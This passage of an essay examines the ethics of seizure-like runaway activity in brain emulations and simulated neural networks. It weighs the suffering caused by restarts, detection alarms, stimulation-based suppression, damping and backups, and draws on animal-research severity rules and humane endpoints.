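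Under Sandberg's principle, we would treat a fly model like a fly, and Ars Technica notes that even strict laboratory rules place few limits on experiments with invertebrates. The runaway activity in Minnick and colleagues' model also stayed fairly local. If that network felt anything, the closest description might be a smell that wouldn't go away, and nothing suggests that it felt terror.

### Slow runs and repeated restarts

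Running an emulation slowly doesn't obviously make its experiences longer. If it runs a thousand times slower than a living brain, a 20-second aura of fear takes more than five and a half hours. But if experience follows the sequence of simulated events, the emulation still feels 20 seconds of fear. Kanai and Ma allow for theories in which continuity in real time matters for consciousness, and under those theories a very slow emulation might not be conscious at all.

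People have more time to notice a problem when an emulation runs slowly than when it runs fast. Ars Technica mentions the possibility of software brains that run a million times faster than ours. At that speed, runaway limbic activity that went unnoticed for one minute would last almost two years for the emulation.

Restarts are a more immediate concern, because each one can bring another onset. If a team restarts an emulation $N$ times, each onset lasts $t$ seconds, and the chance that an onset feels terrible is $p$, the expected amount of terror is

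$$N \times p \times t$$

If an emulation is restarted 500 times and each run has a 20-second onset, the onsets total about 2.8 hours. Even if $p$ is only 1%, the expected duration of terror is 100 seconds. A single run left in a saturated, unconscious state would have only one 20-second onset. Stopping and restarting a broken emulation could therefore cause more suffering than leaving it alone, unless the team fixes the fault first or stops each run before the onset.

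If the program repeats the same onset exactly, the repeat seems to count again. Kanai and Ma think that two physically distinct systems with the same organization have two separate conscious processes, and it seems natural to say the same of two runs on one machine at different times. Someone could disagree, but debugging rarely produces exact repeats, because the team changes something before each new attempt.

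A restored emulation wouldn't remember its earlier runs, so it wouldn't dread the next one. Sandberg says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that an emulation destroyed and restored from a backup suffers only a partial death, which may be less bad than an ordinary one. Restoration may make losing the run less bad, but it doesn't undo the fear the emulation felt before the run ended, just as amnesia doesn't undo a patient's frightening seizure.

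### Metzinger's warning about the first conscious machines

Metzinger (2013), in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, argues that the first conscious machines would be in much the same position as human infants bred for research with cognitive and emotional deficits. Any decent ethics committee would refuse to allow such breeding. The machines' senses would work badly, their control of their bodies would fail, and engineering errors would leave them with many other faults. If they had a self-model tied to the regulation of their own hardware, they might feel each failure of regulation as painful.

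He concludes that nobody should create or risk creating conscious suffering in machines without good reasons. In *Artificial suffering*, Metzinger (2021) goes further and calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He told the Sentience Institute that the ban could end earlier if someone found a good solution, and that he doesn't expect conscious machines soon. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that the case for a ban, as it stands, rests on a category error.

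Runaway excitation closely fits the prediction about defects, whether or not the ban is justified. It is a failure of self-regulation that comes from the kind of small errors early builders would make, and it is most likely while they are still working on the emulation. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) explains that such suffering might also go unchecked, because researchers may be unable to tell when a system becomes conscious or what kind of consciousness it has.

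The prediction's step from defects to suffering is weaker. A severe fault can eliminate consciousness, and by Metzinger's own conditions a machine without a coherent self-model can't suffer. An emulation would be worst off with a moderate fault that kept disturbing its self without destroying it.

Ordinary development could favor emulations with hidden faults. A team will notice a network that saturates immediately and will discard or repair it, but it may keep one with a local fault that doesn't affect the tests, like the unrepaired fly model that could still find its way to odors. Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations as an ethical issue, and Sandberg told Live Science that we would owe care to emulations damaged by flawed scans. Emulations that pass every test despite a hidden fault need at least as much attention, because they run the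 longest.

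## Preventing and stopping seizure-like states in simulations

A hidden fault is easiest to deal with before the emulation runs. Its builders have the whole network in a file, so they can calculate how it should respond to extra input.

### Before a run

A team can use the method that Schuecker and colleagues applied to the macaque model and solve the average-rate equations for both the resting state and the threshold of the high-activity state. A modest disturbance can trigger runaway activity even in a network with low resting activity, so the team has to compare that threshold with the largest disturbance likely to come from noise, planned stimuli or a newly connected region.

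Average-rate equations treat the neurons in a population as interchangeable, so they can miss runaway activity that starts in one tight cluster. They also describe the synapses only as they are when the analysis is done. If the emulation learns, the threshold moves and the team has to repeat it.

Some instability comes from the software. A program simulates a network in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that overly long steps can make neurons fire in synchrony for no biological reason. Running the same network with steps half as long would expose the problem, but would take roughly twice as much computation.

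Linssen and Koene, who both work at Carboncopies, want this kind of check to be part of a much larger set of tests. Some would compare the network's activity with the original brain's, including firing levels, the intervals between spikes, correlations, synchrony and the complexity of responses to stimuli. Others would test the emulated person on mazes, memory tasks, language, planning and personal memories. The aim is to match the original person's results, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. By the same logic, a team that removed the seizures from an emulation of someone with epilepsy would be deliberately lowering the emulation's fidelity score.

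These tests have limits as a safeguard. Linssen and Koene say that no standard battery exists and that passing even a comprehensive one would be necessary but not sufficient. The cognitive tests also come late, because an emulation must already be running, and perhaps conscious, to take them. The activity tests are more useful here because a team can apply them to isolated pieces of an emulation.

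#### Leaving fear until last

Builders could also connect the visual and motor areas first and add the amygdala, hypothalamus, insula and orbitofrontal cortex last, so that the crudest errors show up while the network has less capacity for fear.

Two networks that are stable alone can develop runaway activity when connected. The final connections are therefore among the riskiest, and under this plan they join the fear circuits to the rest of the simulation. A team could reduce the risk by first feeding those circuits recorded activity, which can't respond to their output and so can't create a feedback loop, and then strengthening the real connections in small steps.

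It's less clear when to add the brainstem, because two theories favor different orders. If the network inhibition hypothesis is right, the arousal systems should be added before the limbic circuits, so that a limbic seizure can switch off consciousness. On Merker's theory, feeling depends on the brainstem, so it should be added last.

### Alarms during a run

The simplest alarm monitors firing rate and would detect a saturated network almost at once. It would miss anything like an absence seizure, in which the average rate barely changes, and it could miss a small amount of runaway activity in one region unless it checked each region separately.

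A synchrony alarm would catch bursts that leave the average firing rate normal. But it could also go off during healthy sleep, which has large synchronized waves, and it could miss the advancing front of a focal seizure, where neurons fire out of step with one another. An alarm triggered by a drop in signal complexity across the whole brain might sound only after the frightening part was over, because such a drop suggests that consciousness is already impaired. A drop confined to the temporal lobes is more worrying, because the emulation may still be conscious.

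Checking every region creates many chances for error. If software checks 100 regions every 100 milliseconds and wrongly sounds an alarm once in 10,000 checks, it produces 360 false alarms per simulated hour. Requiring five positive checks in a row would remove nearly all of them if the errors are independent, but each real alarm would come 400 milliseconds later.

One big advantage of simulations over patients is that the program can stop simulated time while it analyzes the latest activity, so a slow analysis doesn't prolong the seizure-like state. The only unavoidable delay is the stretch of activity needed to recognize the problem.

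### Detecting a seizure and pushing the network out of it

In *Designing Patient-Specific Optimal Neurostimulation Patterns for Seizure Suppression*, Sandler, Geng and colleagues (2018) combined an alarm with an automatic response. They built a statistical model of 24 neurons in the hippocampus of one patient with temporal lobe epilepsy. From ten minutes of recordings, they estimated how each neuron's chance of firing depended on its own spikes and those of the other neurons over the previous 100 milliseconds. The model behaved normally until they made the neurons more excitable and reduced the random noise. It then went in and out of seizures lasting from a few seconds to more than a minute.

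The scheme works like this:

1. Average each neuron's spikes over 100 milliseconds to get 24 firing rates.
2. Reduce the 24 rates to five numbers, called principal components, that capture the main ways the rates vary together.
3. Use a clustering program to sort past moments into groups with similar values. It found two, which the researchers labeled "normal" and "seizure".
4. During a new run, assign each moment to one of the two groups.
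5. When the network enters the seizure group, force four chosen neurons to fire for 250 milliseconds, two of them at 180 spikes per second, one at 100 and one at 220.
6. Check again. If the network is still in the seizure group, repeat the stimulation, and otherwise stop.

The second step matters because the seizures affected neurons unevenly. Six neurons did most of the firing, many others kept their usual rates, and two slowed down.

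The four-neuron pattern ended 92% of seizures in 50 trials. Shuffling the frequencies among the same four neurons ended only 5%, and applying the right frequencies to random neurons ended 20%. Stimulating all 24 neurons together did not end seizures at any frequency. Above 180 spikes per second it interrupted them, but they returned as soon as the stimulation stopped. In a two-minute test of the full loop, the untreated network had four seizures lasting 5 to 34 seconds. With treatment, one round of stimulation usually ended a seizure, though one seizure needed two.

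Controlling single neurons this precisely is easy in a simulation but unrealistic in living tissue, where an electrode affects dozens of cells. Other problems would carry over to simulations. The detector has to learn what a seizure looks like from earlier seizures, so it can't protect against the first one, and a new kind of runaway activity might fit neither group. The model also had fixed connections, while an emulation that learns could change until the stimulation pattern no longer works. Sandler and colleagues chose the pattern for how well it lowered firing, so the treatment itself might be frightening if the four neurons were in an amygdala.

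Finding the pattern is a bigger worry, because the search program started every trial with the network already in a seizure. It ran 80 trials at each of 120 settings, repeated each trial three times, and went through two rounds. If both rounds used the full schedule, the network was started in a seizure 57,600 times. At about a third of a second per run, that is more than five hours of simulated time. This is harmless in a model of 24 neurons, but it would be a terrible way to treat an emulation. A team should search on a small piece of the network instead, even though the resulting pattern may work less well in the whole network.

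### Damping, pausing and going back

Damping means weakening excitation or strengthening inhibition until the runaway activity stops. Small changes may do almost nothing. In the one-population example with an outside input of 15, making the recurrent synapses 10% weaker leaves the rate above 99 spikes per second, and the high state disappears only when they are about 39% weaker. In a whole brain, quick, strong damping seems kinder than slow damping, which might calm some regions before others. The emulation could then regain consciousness while its limbic circuits were still running away.

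Pausing the emulation is quicker still. If experience follows the sequence of simulated events, a paused emulation feels nothing, and the team can take its time deciding what to do. But the stored state is mid-seizure, so the seizure continues when the program resumes.

Going back to an earlier saved state avoids that, but may replay the onset. Sandler and colleagues replayed seizures deliberately, starting the model from the same state with the same sequence of random numbers to compare one seizure with and without stimulation. If a team reloads a state saved ten seconds before a runaway and changes nothing, the simulation will repeat those ten seconds and run away again.

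New random numbers may help if chance started the runaway. Suppose a share $q$ of runs from a particular save still ends in one. The expected number of further bad onsets before a good run is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}$$

That is one if $q$ is 50% and nine if it is 90%. If the fault is in the wiring, $q$ may be 100%, in which case retrying won't help. The team would have to use a save from before the fault or repair the fault before restarting.

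Restoring an older backup also erases more of the emulation's life. Linssen and Koene expect companies that host emulations to offer backups at different intervals, and they want clear rules on who is liable when defects or low fidelity cause damage. Switching off a damaged human emulation may not be allowed. According to Live Science, it is uncertain whether scientists could even put one in storage while they tried to make a better version.

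### How animal researchers grade seizures

Epilepsy researchers have caused seizures in rats and mice for decades, and regulators have had to decide how bad those seizures are. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) grades a procedure by the worst effects an individual animal is likely to experience after every appropriate refinement. Its examples of mild, moderate and severe procedures don't include seizures, so grading them requires other guidance.

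Norecopa's *Convulsions and seizures*, a page from Norway's platform for improving animal research, collects British and Swiss guidance. The Swiss grades depend almost entirely on consciousness, which makes them unusually easy to apply to the cases discussed here:

| What happens to the animal | Swiss grade | Closest case in an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Loses consciousness at once and never regains it | Mild | The network saturates at the start, and the team deletes it |
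| Does not lose consciousness at once, but dies without regaining it | Moderate | A conscious onset, then global runaway and deletion |
| Never fully loses consciousness, or wakes up afterward | Severe | Limbic runaway in a conscious emulation, or a seizure followed by recovery |

The British guidance is similar but gives more weight to duration. Generalized seizures that last over an hour, including recovery, are generally classed as severe. Short ones may be moderate if the aftereffects are minor and brief and the animal seems normal between seizures. Both sets of rules count recovery as part of the harm, which fits the evidence that the postictal period may contain more experience than the seizure.

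Animal rules work less well for restarts. In *Severity degrees* (2018), the Swiss food safety and veterinary office (FSVO) says that the effects of repeated procedures add up, but that the severity grade need not rise if the animal can largely recover in between. An emulation restored from a saved state recovers completely every time, so the rule, read literally, would allow 500 terrifying onsets to be graded no higher than one.

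#### Which refinements carry over

*Opportunities for improving animal welfare in rodent models of epilepsy and seizures* (Lidster, Jefferys and colleagues, 2016) is the main expert guidance on making these experiments less harmful. It covers the choice of model, how to induce and record seizures, care around surgery, welfare checks, housing and when to end an experiment. Surgery and housing have no real counterpart in a simulation, but much of the rest does.

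A UCLA policy revised in June 2026 is an example of such advice written as rules. It applies to status epilepticus in rodents, which it defines as more than 30 minutes of continuous seizure activity, or repeated seizures without full recovery between them. Researchers must limit the amount and duration of seizure activity to the minimum that still gives meaningful data. They must watch the animals continuously, and the policy recommends scoring the seizures at least every half hour on a five-stage scale. After two hours at stage 3 (jerking forelimbs) or above, researchers should give an anticonvulsant unless they have justified withholding it. If drugs can't control a prolonged seizure, researchers should consider killing the animal early.

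The equivalent for a simulation would be a maximum duration written into the program, damping in place of a rescue drug, and a condition for ending the run permanently. That condition is a humane endpoint, which NC3Rs' *Humane endpoints* describes as a clear, predictable criterion that replaces a worse outcome such as death. Animal researchers rely on weight loss and visible convulsions, but an emulation may have no body, so its endpoints would have to come from the same imperfect alarms described earlier. A two-hour limit would be far too long for a simulation, because a program can stop it within one time step.

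These measures matter most for simulations meant to study epilepsy, as the Fugaku team hopes to do. Researchers can't prevent the seizure they want to study, but they can keep it short. They could also adapt Europe's "non-recovery" category, which covers procedures done entirely under general anesthesia from which the animal never wakes. They would first suppress the emulation's arousal systems, then start the seizure, and delete the run afterward. Anesthesia can change how a seizure unfolds, though, so this would not suit every experiment.

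Not all of the harm comes from the seizures. In *Design of composite measure schemes for comparative severity assessment*, van Dijk, Koska and colleagues (2020) pooled data on 205 rats from three kinds of epilepsy experiment. In one, called kindling, researchers stimulated the amygdala briefly five days a week until the rat had had ten generalized seizures. In the other two, they caused status epilepticus and ended it with drugs after 90 minutes or four hours, and the rats later had spontaneous seizures. The study scored how badly the rats were affected by combining measures of burrowing, movement, time spent with other rats and preference for sweet water. About half the rats in the status epilepticus groups fell into the worst category and none of the kindled rats did, although both had comparable numbers of seizures per week.

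van Dijk and colleagues conclude that lasting changes in emotional state matter more than the seizures themselves. Their tests covered the weeks afterward and couldn't measure what a rat felt during a seizure, so the comparison is incomplete. It does suggest checking an emulation's behavior long after a seizure has ended. Restoring a save from before the seizure would remove lasting changes, and this is one respect in which an emulation could be better off than a rat.

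### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might work far better than real ones, because "you literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." A programmer can delete a signal completely, without the side effects that a drug can have on the liver.

The weakness, as the article itself notes, is that pain is not the only way to suffer. For an unstable emulation the main concern is fear, and nobody knows which signals to leave out to prevent it. Silencing the amygdala might not be enough, since some seizures cause panic without any recorded spread to it. Silencing the insula could remove a person's fear or, if Picard is right about ecstatic seizures, produce bliss. A crude block might also stop the emulation from showing fear without stopping the fear itself, and observers would then think the treatment had worked.

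Leaving out circuits changes the experiment too. A model of temporal lobe epilepsy without an amygdala lacks part of what its builders want to study, and removing any large group of neurons can upset the balance of excitation and inhibition elsewhere. Virtual painkillers are most promising for experiments that don't need the limbic system.

### Are precautions premature?

Current models give little reason for alarm. Sandberg recalls realizing, as he turned off his office computer, that he was deleting a neural network, then deciding that it was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was squashing as he walked. About a decade ago, he told Ars Technica that no simulation at the time worried him, though he expected that to change within a few years. Models have grown enormously since then, but those that have developed runaway activity mostly lack the circuits that would make terror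 likely.

Precautions could also do harm. Sandberg (2015) notes in *How much should we care for virtual mice?* that simulations may replace many animal experiments. If strict rules made simulated seizures slow and expensive to study, some researchers would go back to using real rats, which are much more likely to suffer than any current model.

The usual reply is that precautions take little effort, which is true of some. An automatic stop when firing stays too high takes a few lines of code and saves computing time, since saturated runs are rarely informative. A rule against unattended restarts is also easy to adopt and saves computing time. A team would want both even if it were certain that its model felt nothing, so the chance of suffering doesn't have to be large to justify them.

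Other measures are more demanding. Shorter time steps multiply the computation needed, a full set of fidelity tests takes staff and time, and adding the fear circuits last could delay a project by months. The extra work is hard to justify for today's fly networks and isolated pieces of cortex, but much easier to justify for a mammal model that joins the cortex to working arousal and limbic systems. A team should decide at what point it will require these measures before it has such a model running and a deadline to meet.
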